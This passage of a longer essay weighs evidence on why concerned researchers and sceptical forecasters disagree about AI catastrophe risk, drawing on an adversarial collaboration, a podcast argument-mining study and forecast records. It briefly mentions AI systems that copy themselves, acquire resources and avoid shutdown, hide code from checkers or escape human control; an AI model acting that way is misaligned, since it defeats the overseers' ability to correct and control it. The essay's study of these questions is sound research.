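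A third participant objected that such an explanation is too easy to vary. One could equally say that AI developers have an incentive to play down the danger to protect their profits and reputations. The same argument could also be made about nuclear war or climate change. This participant accepted that motivated reasoning exists and may explain part of the gap, but wanted more evidence before believing the explanation.

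The objection works against anyone who offers an incentive as proof. If the same kind of story could have been told whatever the estimates were, it isn't evidence of who is right. But making the reverse accusation doesn't refute the original one, because safety workers and developers could both be biased, in opposite directions and by different amounts. To decide which group's claims to discount more, one has to look for a difference between the groups that could have turned out otherwise.

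One of the participants had found such a difference in the tournament's report, which showed that 42% of the specialists had attended effective altruist meetups, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Nobody can use that difference to make the same argument against the superforecasters. It is also independent in Vavova's sense, because it can be established without deciding how dangerous AI is. It makes the specialists' testimony look less like that of the independent observer, and gives some support to the view that a movement's outlook has raised the experts' average.

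But the difference doesn't show that the meetups changed anyone's mind, let alone by how much. Specialists may have gone because they were already worried, or they may have heard good arguments there. Selection could have affected the superforecasters too. Someone in the discussion pointed out that forecasters who became alarmed about AI may already have left general forecasting for safety research, which would lower the average estimate of the group they left.

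Some of the gap may be unrelated to anyone's outlook. The participant who cited the meetup figures noted that the forecasters had received a list of earlier estimates, mostly around 5%, and suggested that the specialists had stayed close to those estimates while the superforecasters were more willing to depart from them. The wording of a question can also matter enormously. When the researchers reworded the extinction question for members of the public, the public's estimate fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million.

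## Where the two sides' stated reasons part

Critics usually infer what lies behind an estimate of AI risk from the speaker's friends, funders or job. Another approach is to compare the reasons each side gives and find where they diverge. If the concerned and the sceptics mostly disagree about what is good or worth protecting, some sign of it should appear there. One research team looked for it by bringing 22 people together to argue for two months, and another by using language models to analyse eight years of podcast interviews.

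### Eight weeks of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the first study in April and May 2023, and a version of it appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 2025. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree and what evidence would change their minds. Some people who read the results of Tetlock's 2022 tournament suspected that the superforecasters had given low estimates because they had never properly encountered the arguments. Rosenberg and colleagues designed the new study partly to test this explanation.

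Eleven sceptics took part, nine of them superforecasters. All had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament. The eleven concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well, and the organisers expected each of them to put that chance above 10%. Open Philanthropy paid for the study. Its staff also suggested people for the concerned group and recommended some of the sceptics' background reading.

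A foundation that funds AI safety work helped choose the people who would argue that AI is dangerous, so we can't infer from these eleven people what concerned researchers in general believe. But the arrangement probably didn't tilt the result in the funder's favour, since a funder with an agenda would have wanted its preferred advocates to persuade the sceptics, and they didn't.

Everyone estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The definition covered human extinction and any collapse that, for at least a million years, kept the world economy's yearly output below $1 trillion (about a hundredth of its 2022 level) or the population below a million. Applying it doesn't require a view about posthumans or lost potential.

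The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics read essays by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, and most of them questioned experts from organisations such as DeepMind. Every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other side and had to summarise the other's view.

After the debate, the concerned group's median estimate had fallen from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%. Each median had moved by a fifth, which reduced the gap from 250-fold to about 170-fold. The debate may have contributed little to this modest convergence. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six attributed the change to how policymakers and the public had reacted to the newly released GPT-4. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates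 on reflection and four lowered them.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap. At the end, participants listed the best arguments for each side, and each group's list of the other side's arguments closely resembled the one that side wrote for itself. One sceptic, given the alias Blake, adopted the concerned group's perspective so fully when summarising its case that Blake complained about the sceptics' "smug dismissiveness".

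Scholars who try adversarial collaboration commonly argue for a long time and barely change their minds, so doing this is not enough to show that someone is an ideologue. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey in which about 34% of participants said that they or their opponent had changed their beliefs. Another 24% said that nobody had, and the rest said it was complicated. The paper also found that scholars rarely abandon their original theory, though they often come away with a more nuanced one.

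### Why the best crux closed so little of the gap

The participants also looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change someone's estimate of the main risk. They and the organisers came up with about 250 ideas, mostly about events that would or wouldn't happen by 2030, and turned the most promising into forecasting questions. For each question, a participant gave the chance of the event and the risk of catastrophe if it happened. The researchers could then work out the risk if it didn't happen, because a consistent person's estimates have to satisfy this equation:

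estimate now = (chance of the event × estimate if it happens) + (chance of no event × estimate if it doesn't)

A good crux for two people is one that they can expect to leave them closer together. The best one concerned METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. Would METR or a similar group conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown outside the laboratory? This was the strongest crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant. For the pair with the median score, Blake and a concerned participant with the alias Yael, the numbers were as follows:

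| Risk of catastrophe by 2100 | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| If testers find these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| If they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Blake gave the event a 15% chance and Yael gave it 31.5%, which the researchers combined into 22.2%. The expected gap after 2030 is therefore 0.222 × 30.3 plus 0.778 × 19.2, or about 21.7 points. That is only one point less than the gap now, a reduction of just under 5%. (Rosenberg and colleagues use a logarithmic measure of disagreement and get 5.35%.)

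If testers found the dangerous abilities, Blake and Yael would end up further apart, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake would hardly react. The gap between them is most likely to narrow if several more years pass without such a finding, which would reassure Yael.

Blake reacts less than most sceptics would. The median sceptic's estimate would rise tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, but the median sceptic gives the event only a 1% chance, so it contributes little to the expected change. This is partly arithmetic, because anyone who thought they had more than a 10% chance of later putting the risk above 1% would already have to put it above 0.1%. A sceptic can therefore be open to evidence and still expect to learn almost nothing from it, so low scores on these cruxes are not a sign of dogmatism.

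The two groups also wanted to know different things. The concerned group's best cruxes were mostly about alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. If experts chosen by the concerned group agreed by 2030 that someone had solved this problem in theory, the median concerned estimate would fall to 2%. Both groups' median forecast for such an agreement was 5%, but it wouldn't change the median sceptic's estimate. Sceptics were more interested in whether anybody would develop technology capable of killing everyone, and whether developers would have to shut down an expensive AI system because it had sought power. Several popular topics were useless as cruxes for both groups, including whether the US economy would grow by 4% a year and whether the government would require companies to test AI before releasing it.

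The groups disagreed sharply about whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in any year before 2070. The concerned group's median probability was 43% and the sceptics' was 2%, and every sceptic gave a lower probability than every concerned participant. But ten of the 22 participants thought that such growth would mean a higher risk of catastrophe, eight thought a lower one, and four thought it would make no difference. The concerned group split six to five, with the majority saying that the risk would be lower. Some participants argued that AI must be fairly controllable if people can get so much useful work out of it, and others argued that anything so productive would also be powerful enough to be dangerous. If the members of each group were reciting a party line, they would probably have agreed with one another on this basic question.

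### Whose change of mind would count

For both groups, the most informative question about events before 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The sceptics' question was whether the tournament's superforecasters, whose median estimate of extinction from AI had been about 0.4%, would put it at 5% or more. If they did, the median sceptic's estimate of catastrophe would rise to 1%. The concerned group's question was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would say their estimates had halved. If so, the median concerned estimate would fall to 6%.

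Seven of the nine sceptics who answered the question said that what the alignment researchers thought would make no difference to them. One explained that these researchers seemed to think very differently, so if they were unconvincing now, a later change of mind might not mean much either. The concerned participants paid more attention to the superforecasters than the sceptics did to the alignment researchers, but they still trusted their own side's experts far more.

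This result is the strongest support for the view that social surroundings shape estimates of AI risk. But it has an innocent explanation, which Rosenberg and colleagues think is more likely. If people whose reasoning you trust have become less worried by 2030, they have probably seen surprising evidence, and it makes sense to respond to that evidence before you know exactly what it is. The less flattering explanation is that people defer to their friends and colleagues. The study can't separate the two, but under either explanation, researchers who all watch the same few people don't provide independent evidence.

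### Agreement over a thousand years

At one participant's suggestion, the researchers also asked about a wider range of bad outcomes over a longer period. These included extinction caused by AI, a halving of the human population, and a fall in average well-being to below 4 on a scale of 10. The concerned group's median estimate was that AI had a 40% chance of causing at least one of them in the next thousand years, and the sceptics' was 30%. The timing was very different:

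| When AI first causes one of these outcomes | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

(Each figure is a separate median, so the columns don't add up to exactly 100%.)

The two groups do agree, but the longer period explains only part of the agreement. In the first row, which stops at 2100 like the original question, the concerned group's estimate is already less than five times the sceptics', compared with about 170 times for existential catastrophe. Most of the narrowing therefore comes from counting milder disasters, which raises the sceptics' estimate more than sixtyfold, from 0.12% to 7.6%, but less than doubles the concerned group's.

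Sceptics gave a 4% chance that people would misuse AI by 2100 in a way that greatly reduced human well-being, slightly higher than the concerned group's 2%. The largest disagreement was about AI killing everyone on purpose, which the concerned group put at 12% and the sceptics at 0.02%. The gap was still large when the researchers asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, with medians of 32% for the concerned group and 1% for the sceptics.

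Journalists will get very different impressions of the same sceptic depending on whether they ask about extinction or serious harm. Answering either question requires a forecast, but deciding which matters more is a value judgement.

Several sceptics objected to the idea that they weren't worried. One said that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another thought a 1% chance of most of humanity dying called for the same policies as a 25% chance. These sceptics disagreed with the concerned group about the forecast but not necessarily about what governments should do.

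### From doing people's work to running the world

Both groups thought it very likely that, by 2100, AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work. Someone who suspects the concerned group of a techno-utopian outlook would expect it to be the more confident of the two, but its median was 88% and the sceptics' was 90%. If catastrophe requires AI at that level, the risk once such AI exists is roughly 23% for the concerned group (20% ÷ 88%) and 0.13% for the sceptics (0.12% ÷ 90%), so almost the entire gap between them concerns what happens after that point.

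The concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force determining the future was 2045. The sceptics' median was 2450, and three of them answered "never". Not everyone thought this change would be bad. So the typical sceptic expects machines to become better than us at nearly all mental work, but expects humans to remain in charge for several centuries after that.

Sceptics expected such a long delay for several reasons. Self-driving cars handled ordinary roads long before they could cope with everything a driver meets, and they thought other work would also have a long tail of tasks that still needed people. They also thought that robots might take much longer than software to become capable, and that an AI would need some control over physical things to hold power. Societies might also decide not to use the most powerful systems, or find them too expensive. The sceptics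 gave a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 without using it widely, compared with 4% for the concerned group.

People can investigate these claims about machines, factories and governments. But Rosenberg and colleagues also traced the disagreement to starting points that have little to do with AI. Sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group gave more weight to the extinctions of large mammals on most continents after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. Both precedents are accurate, but it is hard to know which one AI will resemble, and a person's outlook could influence their answer even if they have the facts right.

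The groups also used arguments with many steps in opposite ways. Sceptics said that many things would have to go wrong before humanity died out, so multiplying their probabilities gives a small risk. One concerned participant replied that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive. If five things must go right and each has a 90% chance, the chance of survival is only 59% and the risk is 41%. Either calculation could be correct, depending on how the world works, but people can easily choose one without noticing.

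The Forecasting Research Institute wondered whether personality might affect these starting points. Sceptics spent longer on each question and were more likely to meet deadlines, which may mean they were more conscientious. Some early readers of the report guessed that the concerned group was more open to new experiences. Nobody measured either trait, and the institute lists the question for future study. Because the two groups failed to converge, it also asks how far people's beliefs come from explicit arguments, rather than from worldviews that are hard to put into words or even motives unrelated to the truth.

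### Arguments from one podcast

The collaboration had only 22 participants, all chosen because they disagreed strongly, so it could have missed disagreements that matter elsewhere. The second study, *Why They Disagree*, covers far more people but has much less information about each. Koçak and colleagues collected nearly every episode of the *Lex Fridman Podcast* from April 2018 to March 2026. They used language models to summarise what each guest said about the risks and effects of AI, and to extract 1,943 conclusions with the premises that supported them. Two models worked separately at each stage, and a third compared their answers and made the final decision.

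The models sorted premises into five types and added any that an argument needed but the speaker had left out. In the LeCun and Yampolskiy example below, one such premise is that nobody has ever kept complex software free of bugs indefinitely.

The researchers paired each of the 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk with each of the 106 pessimistic ones, leaving out pairs from the same speaker, which gave 9,182 pairs. The models classified 7,526 of these as real conflicts, meaning that one person couldn't hold both conclusions. They then looked for the particular premises that clashed, and marked a clash as a root unless settling another clash would make it disappear.

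| Type of premise | Example from the podcast | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | An AI assistant will block manipulative messages, as a spam filter does | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | Superintelligence will emerge gradually | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Factual | AI systems train on computers connected to the internet | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Evaluative | Extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof | 16.6% | 11.1% |
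| Definitional | Permanently controlling superintelligence is like building a perpetual safety machine | 5.5% | 4.0% |

About two-thirds of the root disagreements are about causes or forecasts, although less than 40% of the speakers' premises are. Speakers on each side cite many facts but seldom dispute the other side's. Values also account for a smaller share of the root disagreements than of the premises.

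Disagreements about values make up 16% of all the clashes but only 11% of the roots, so they are relatively likely to depend on some other disagreement. This is plausible, since two people may clash over whether releasing a new AI model is reckless only because one of them thinks the model could help somebody build a weapon and the other doesn't.

When Koçak and colleagues applied the same method to arguments about AI and human relationships, 29.6% of the root disagreements were evaluative, so the low figure for values doesn't simply mean that the models were bad at spotting disagreements about values. Eugenia Kuyda, who makes a companion chatbot, said that 80% of conversations with it made people feel better. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman, speaking in a different episode, gave no reason to doubt such figures, but he thinks contact with a real human is preferable. A study of users' moods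 couldn't settle that disagreement, though studies might settle much of what divides people on existential risk.

### LeCun and Yampolskiy

Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of modern neural networks, told Fridman that the catastrophic risks of AI are overstated and can be managed through gradual development and countermeasures. He expects machines to become as smart as a cat before they become as smart as a person, so engineers can add safeguards at each stage. He compares this to turbojets, which engineers made safe through decades of refinement without first discovering a general theory of safety. He also argues that people can use good AI systems against any that go rogue, and that every powerful technology in the past has led somebody to invent defences.

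The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks that controlling a superintelligent machine forever is as impossible as perpetual motion. He says it would require the most complex software ever written to have no bugs, and to stay that way for a century or more while the system rewrites itself. He adds that the system could store parts of its code where nobody is checking. He argues that people can repair the damage from an ordinary software failure but could not recover from extinction.

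The models found seven clashes between these arguments and reduced them to three roots:

- Will AI's abilities grow gradually enough for safety measures to keep up? (Forecast)
- Could good AI systems stop rogue ones before the damage became irreversible? (Causal)
- Does the long history of successful countermeasures tell us anything about a disaster that allows no second chance? (Factual)

The other four disagreements all depend on the first. For example, the turbojet is a good analogy if engineers will have decades to learn from small failures, but not if the first serious failure kills everyone.

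Koçak and colleagues conclude that LeCun and Yampolskiy aren't divided by values, since both regard human extinction as unacceptable. Researchers can investigate how suddenly AI systems acquire new abilities even if the two men disagree about transhumanism or the worth of future generations.

That conclusion is a little too quick. LeCun says that the risk is manageable, and Yampolskiy says that nobody can guarantee safety permanently. These claims are more compatible than they sound. Nobody can guarantee that an airliner will never crash, but most people still call flying safe. LeCun and Yampolskiy seem to differ partly over how much assurance they want before anyone builds a superintelligent machine, and that standard depends partly on values. But the models extracted no evaluative premises from either argument, so a disagreement about acceptable risk could only appear in the results as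 a disagreement about something else. That looks very much like what happened in one of the seven clashes, which the models labelled causal, over whether gradual improvement can "guarantee lasting AI safety".

The same problem is clearer in a comparison of Andreessen and Yudkowsky. Andreessen says that arguments for existential risk make no testable predictions, while Yudkowsky describes step by step how an AI might escape human control. The models classified the clash over testability as factual. Koçak and colleagues say the dispute is partly about what kind of claim counts as evidence, and they admit that their five types don't separate such disputes from ordinary disagreements about the world. The share of disagreements that involve values could therefore be higher than 11.1%, though nobody knows by how much.

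Two doctoral students accepted 196 of 200 extracted arguments without reservation, which suggests that the models captured the speakers' reasoning fairly well. But human readers didn't check the later stage, in which the models picked out clashing premises and classified each clash by type. The percentages also describe only guests whom one host chose for one show. Fridman often interviews engineers and scientists, and a host who favored bishops and trade unionists might have heard more arguments about values.

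### Reasons and causes

Koçak and colleagues cite the adversarial collaboration as independent support for their view that the disagreement isn't mainly moral. Both studies found that people on opposite sides expect different things to happen, for different causal reasons. But the collaboration is weaker evidence about values than Koçak and colleagues suggest. Its main question was how likely a precisely defined event was, so participants had little reason to discuss how bad the event would be or how much anyone should sacrifice to prevent it. With values left out of the question, the disagreements it found would naturally be about other things.

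Together, the studies are still good evidence against one version of the charge, that people call AI an existential danger mainly because they care about 10¹⁶ future lives. If that were true, their arguments with sceptics should keep coming back to the worth of those lives, but they don't. The concerned participants also gave far higher probabilities than the sceptics for a catastrophe defined without reference to future generations, and caring about those generations doesn't in itself explain the difference.

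The studies reveal much less about motivated reasoning. Imagine two people who both tell an interviewer that AI will improve gradually, so engineers will have time to make it safe. One has spent years studying how AI systems improve. The other owns shares in an AI company and accepted the first reassuring argument she heard. Because they give the same reason, any method that relies on stated reasons will treat them the same. This is also true of two people who both say that AI will escape our control, if one has studied the problem and the other has always been drawn to apocalyptic ideas.

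A person who wants a particular conclusion about AI also has little reason to argue about values, because a convenient forecast would serve her better and nobody can check it yet. If motivated reasoning were widespread, we would therefore expect many disagreements about forecasts and causes, which is what both studies found. But we would expect the same if everyone were reasoning honestly about a difficult question, so this finding can't help us choose between the two explanations.

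Koçak and colleagues argue that they have dealt with hidden values by having the models fill in unstated premises. This works for a value the argument needs. For example, someone who says automation is an emergency because it increases inequality must think inequality is bad. But the shareholder's argument is complete without her wish to protect her investment, so there would be no reason for the models to add it. The researchers say they "make no claims about why speakers make the arguments they do".

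The one hint about causes in their data is that, across all the AI topics on the podcast, guests from industry were less likely than academics to reach pessimistic conclusions. Self-interest, selection and inside knowledge could each explain this. Once the researchers controlled for topic, optimists and pessimists used a similar mix of facts, forecasts, causes and values, so the form of an argument doesn't show whether a speaker is biased either.

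A critic can therefore still say that values distort estimates of AI risk, but has to say which step in the argument they affect, not just that the concerned are longtermists or that the sceptics care about money. That step might be the assumption by sceptics in the collaboration that humans will stay in charge for centuries after machines outperform them at nearly all mental work, or the concerned group's assumption that AI will treat us as we treated the mammoths. The critic then needs evidence from outside the arguments themselves that people find these assumptions plausible because of what they want or whom they know.

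## Evidence that could show which beliefs are driven by values

To detect values that people don't mention when explaining their estimates of AI risk, a researcher has to work out how values would affect those estimates and then look for those effects. She can propose different remedies for the same danger, compare the estimates of people who want different futures, check who changed their mind after a failed forecast, or ask each side to argue the other's case.

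### Do values predict estimates?

If values distort estimates of AI risk, people who know the same things but want different futures should give different probabilities, whereas their values should make no difference if the estimates follow the evidence.

Differences in knowledge can look like differences in values. Suppose 80 out of 100 transhumanists have read the arguments for AI risk, but only 20 out of 100 other people have. Everyone who has read them puts the risk at 10%, and everyone else puts it at 2%. The transhumanists' average is then 8.4% and the others' is 3.6%, even though transhumanists and others who have done the same reading give the same estimate. But if the transhumanists' hopes led them to books that argue only one side, comparing only people who have done the same reading would hide the influence of those hopes.

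There is little relevant data. Field's survey of AI experts comes closest to what the test requires, because Field measured knowledge as well as beliefs, but didn't ask about the probability of catastrophe. One of the survey's nine statements was partly moral. It said that some AIs, now or in the future, may have a welfare of their own that we should care about. Fifty-seven percent of the experts agreed, and Field reports that their answers hardly correlated with their other beliefs about AI. This is weak evidence against the idea that moral outlook drives those beliefs.

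Field also says that support for the statement was similar across professions, but in the survey safety researchers averaged 4.29 on a five-point scale and academics 3.29. There were only about ten safety researchers, so the difference could be noise. The statement is also partly a forecast, so someone may reject it because she thinks machines will never feel anything.

Experts' views on risk were correlated with their views on when to build AGI. Those who wanted it soon averaged 3.4 out of 5 for agreement that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, while those who never wanted it averaged 1.8. This could be because people who doubt that anyone could switch AGI off have an obvious reason not to want it built, or, as a critic could argue, because people believe what suits them. A preferred date for AGI depends on both people's values and their forecasts, so it can't measure values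 alone.

Surveys about priorities have the same problem. In the survey of effective altruists mentioned in the discussion of Barnett's views, those who called AI risk a top priority were more likely to place most of the future's value in digital minds. This link between a moral view and a ranking is neither surprising nor improper. Kestin and Soares cite two polls on whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In 2023, 70% of US voters agreed, and in 2024 about 40% of Harvard undergraduates did. According to the *Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI* (2024), students who had taken a computer science class in AI were more likely to agree. As with Field's experts, this could reflect either knowledge or selection.

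The 2022 forecasting tournament provides better evidence about rankings. Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, report how participants would have divided an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among efforts to prevent different existential risks. Both the superforecasters and the experts gave AI the largest share. The superforecasters did so even though they had few ties to effective altruism and their median estimate of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38%, about an eighth of the AI experts' 3%.

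This result is evidence against the view that only a techno-utopian would rank AI so highly. But the list included only existential risks, so participants could not choose options such as malaria nets, and they had spent months discussing the subject. When the superforecasters divided a hypothetical $50 billion after the tournament, in a world with no existing spending on such risks, they also put nuclear war ahead of AI.

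Surveys of the public include far more people but reveal less about what they believe. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports that 47.9% of participants agreed that AI is likely to cause human extinction, and 57.2% agreed that humanity will be able to control powerful AI systems. These figures add up to 105.1%, so at least 5% of participants agreed with both statements. *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an online study in which most people rejected extremely negative views of AI. If answers depend this much on the question, a correlation between politics and fear of AI may partly reflect differences in how people read the question.

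In the study that Hedrih describes, people who were less neurotic, less lonely and more agreeable took a more favourable view of AI's large-scale effects, as did people who knew more about technology. This fits Hinton's remark that his worry comes partly from being mildly depressed, but it concerns personality rather than values.

Psychologists have also tested something close to the charge that fear of AI is a secular religion. *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* (Petrova, 2026) reports a survey in which Matthew Billet and colleagues asked 1,409 US adults how soon the world will end, whether humans or God will cause it, how much control they personally have over it, and whether it will be a good thing. Each person then assessed one of five kinds of global risk, one of which included unregulated AI. People who thought the end was near rated their assigned risk as more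 severe, and so did people who thought humans would cause it. These links remained after the researchers controlled for traits including neuroticism, political conservatism and religious fundamentalism.

The questionnaire doesn't separate people who were expecting doom anyway from people who concluded from the evidence that AI will soon kill everyone, because both would say that the end is near and that humans will cause it. So the survey can't show whether, as a critic could say, apocalyptic people would see an apocalypse in any evidence. One result also fits poorly with the charge that concern about AI risk is a secular religion. Most of the people accused of this are nonreligious, and nonreligious participants thought the end was less imminent than religious participants did.

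One survey did ask for probabilities, though about conscious AI rather than catastrophe. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports a May 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults. Of the public, 41% thought developers should never choose to build AI that has subjective experiences, compared with 17% of the researchers. The median probability that such systems will exist by 2100 was 60% among the public and 70% among the researchers. These group figures could hide individuals whose wishes do affect their forecasts. Still, the two groups made similar predictions despite large differences in what they wanted and what they knew.

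### Does the remedy change the diagnosis?

A patient's belief that she is ill shouldn't depend on whether her doctor recommends surgery or tablets. Similarly, someone who follows the evidence about a danger should think it equally likely whatever remedy is proposed, while someone whose belief is driven by her values will doubt the danger when she dislikes the remedy.

Campbell and Kay (2014), in *Solution Aversion*, tested this on climate change. In the experiment, described in Duke Today's *Denying Problems When We Don't Like the Solutions* (2014), Republicans and Democrats read that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees this century, and then assessed a policy for dealing with it. When the policy was a carbon tax or some other regulation, 22% of Republicans believed that temperatures would rise at least that much, compared with 55% when it relied on the free market, for example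 through green technology. The policy made no difference to what Democrats believed.

This doesn't mean that Democrats are better reasoners, since neither policy was likely to offend them. In an experiment on crime, Campbell and Kay tested a remedy that liberals dislike. When the proposed solution to violent home break-ins was looser gun control, participants who favoured strict gun laws were more likely to downplay how common the break-ins were.

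The experiments were small, with 120 to 188 participants each. Even if the climate experiment was the largest and its participants were split evenly between the parties and the policies, each percentage would describe only 47 people. The true effect on Republicans could then be anywhere from about 15 to 50 points, which is still large.

A sensible Republican might have answered this way. The carbon tax might have suggested that the warning came from political opponents, and it would be reasonable to trust the warning less if such people tend to exaggerate. The percentages also show only how many people accepted the forecast, not how confident they were. As Rudner argued, it makes sense to want more evidence before accepting a claim if acting on it will be expensive. A Republican who was 60% sure in both cases might therefore have accepted the forecast when the remedy was cheap and rejected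 it when it was a tax. Confidence in green technology can't explain the result, because someone who expected it to work should have predicted less warming, not more.

An experiment on AI could avoid that last problem by asking participants for a probability. Hoes and Gilardi have already run large experiments on how people judge AI's dangers, in which they varied the threat that participants read about. Other researchers could use much the same method but vary the remedy.

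Existing surveys offer a hint about what would happen. NatCen, a British social research institute, cites US studies from 2021 and 2023 in which conservatives tended to see AI as risky but opposed regulating it. If they had reacted to AI as Campbell and Kay's Republicans reacted to climate change, their opposition to regulation should have led them to decide that AI was safe. This is mild evidence against solution aversion in this case, although "risky" in such surveys need not mean catastrophic.

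It may also be out of date. When those researchers did their work, few voters had heard a politician campaign on AI regulation. People have less reason to deny a problem when nobody is demanding a solution they oppose. By the 2026 midterms, both camps were spending tens of millions of dollars on the subject. Dolan (2026) reports in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* that North Americans' beliefs about AI's economic effects already tend to follow existing political divides.

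Solution aversion could also affect people who are worried about AI risk. If it does, and if Cremer and Kemp are right that techno-utopians need AI for the future they want, techno-utopians would likely give a lower estimate of the risk when the proposed remedy is a permanent ban. Someone who fears AI mainly because she distrusts the companies would likely give a lower estimate when the remedy is to let those companies build defensive AI as fast as possible.

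### Who changed their minds when forecasts came due?

A forecaster who follows the evidence should change her mind when something happens that she thought very unlikely. Someone defending a conclusion will more often explain the surprise away. This test has an advantage over surveys because people commit to their forecasts before they know the outcome.

By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the probabilities that each group had given to four achievements in AI, all of which happened:

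| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, but the superforecasters did so by more in all four cases. The experts had given each result two to four times as much probability as the superforecasters had. For someone who had thought the two groups equally likely to understand AI progress better, any one of these results should have raised confidence in the experts from 50% to between 68% and 79%. All four together amount to little more than one surprise, because they reflect the same rapid improvement in language models.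 Multiplying the four ratios together would treat the results as independent and give 98%, which is too high.

The experts' advantage disappeared on other subjects. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters predicted $4.50, but the real price was $7.50. Both groups also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air, and the experts' error was about twice as large. Across all the questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. So experts may generally expect their own technology to advance quickly, and the AI experts happened to work on one that did. This would be a bias of outlook, though a much more ordinary one than techno-utopianism.

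More recent forecasts have mostly erred in the same direction. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, reviewed 18 months of them in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies had passed $100 billion by July.

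AI's progress in mathematics surprised almost everyone. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of open questions in mathematics. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Karger, Murphy and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. He had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027, and calls his estimate "woefully off".

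Anyone who ignored the predictions of AI company leaders would have made worse forecasts, even though those leaders profit from excitement about AI. It is right to discount a biased speaker's claims if you know nothing else about the speaker, but a record of accurate predictions is a reason to discount them less.

Todd's comparison is not neutral, because he has argued for years that AI might advance very quickly and he chose which forecasts to discuss. But he also reports that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have had no large effect on employment or economic output by now. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration tended to assume that the world changes slowly. AI has improved much faster than they would have guessed, but the economy has so far behaved roughly as they would have expected.

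#### Why accuracy about capabilities isn't enough

The risk of catastrophe depends on whether AI becomes extremely powerful and on what happens if it does. A mathematics score is evidence only about the first, so the experts' better record on AI gives at most partial support to their higher estimates of catastrophe.

After the tournament, the institute asked participants how likely extinction would be if people developed AGI by 2070. Hadshar's figures show how much of the disagreement would survive:

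| Median chance of human extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| From AI, with no assumption about AGI | 0.225% | 2% |
| If AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% |

(These medians cover only the people who answered the later survey, so they differ from those for the whole tournament.)

If a superforecaster and an expert both became certain that AGI was coming, the superforecaster's estimate of the risk of extinction would therefore rise more than fourfold. The expert's estimate would still be six times as high, down only from about nine times. The remaining disagreement is about whether people could control such a machine, and no forecasts about that can be checked yet.

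The institute found no significant correlation between the tournament participants' short-range accuracy and their estimates of any long-term risk. A correlation would have been some evidence about which estimates of catastrophe to trust. However, most of the scored questions had nothing to do with AI, so the result is better evidence about forecasting skill in general than about understanding of AI.

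#### Responses to the evidence of 2026

The tournament can show who was wrong but not who later changed their mind, because participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022. A newer panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public allows a rough comparison. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, panellists estimated in May and June 2026 how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills over 10% of humanity within five years. The tournament used nearly the same definition.

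| AI catastrophe by 2100 | Median estimate |
|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | 2.13% |
| Tournament AI experts, 2022 | 12% |
| Panel experts, 2026, if AI progress up to 2030 is slow | 2% |
| Panel experts, 2026, if it is rapid | 10% |

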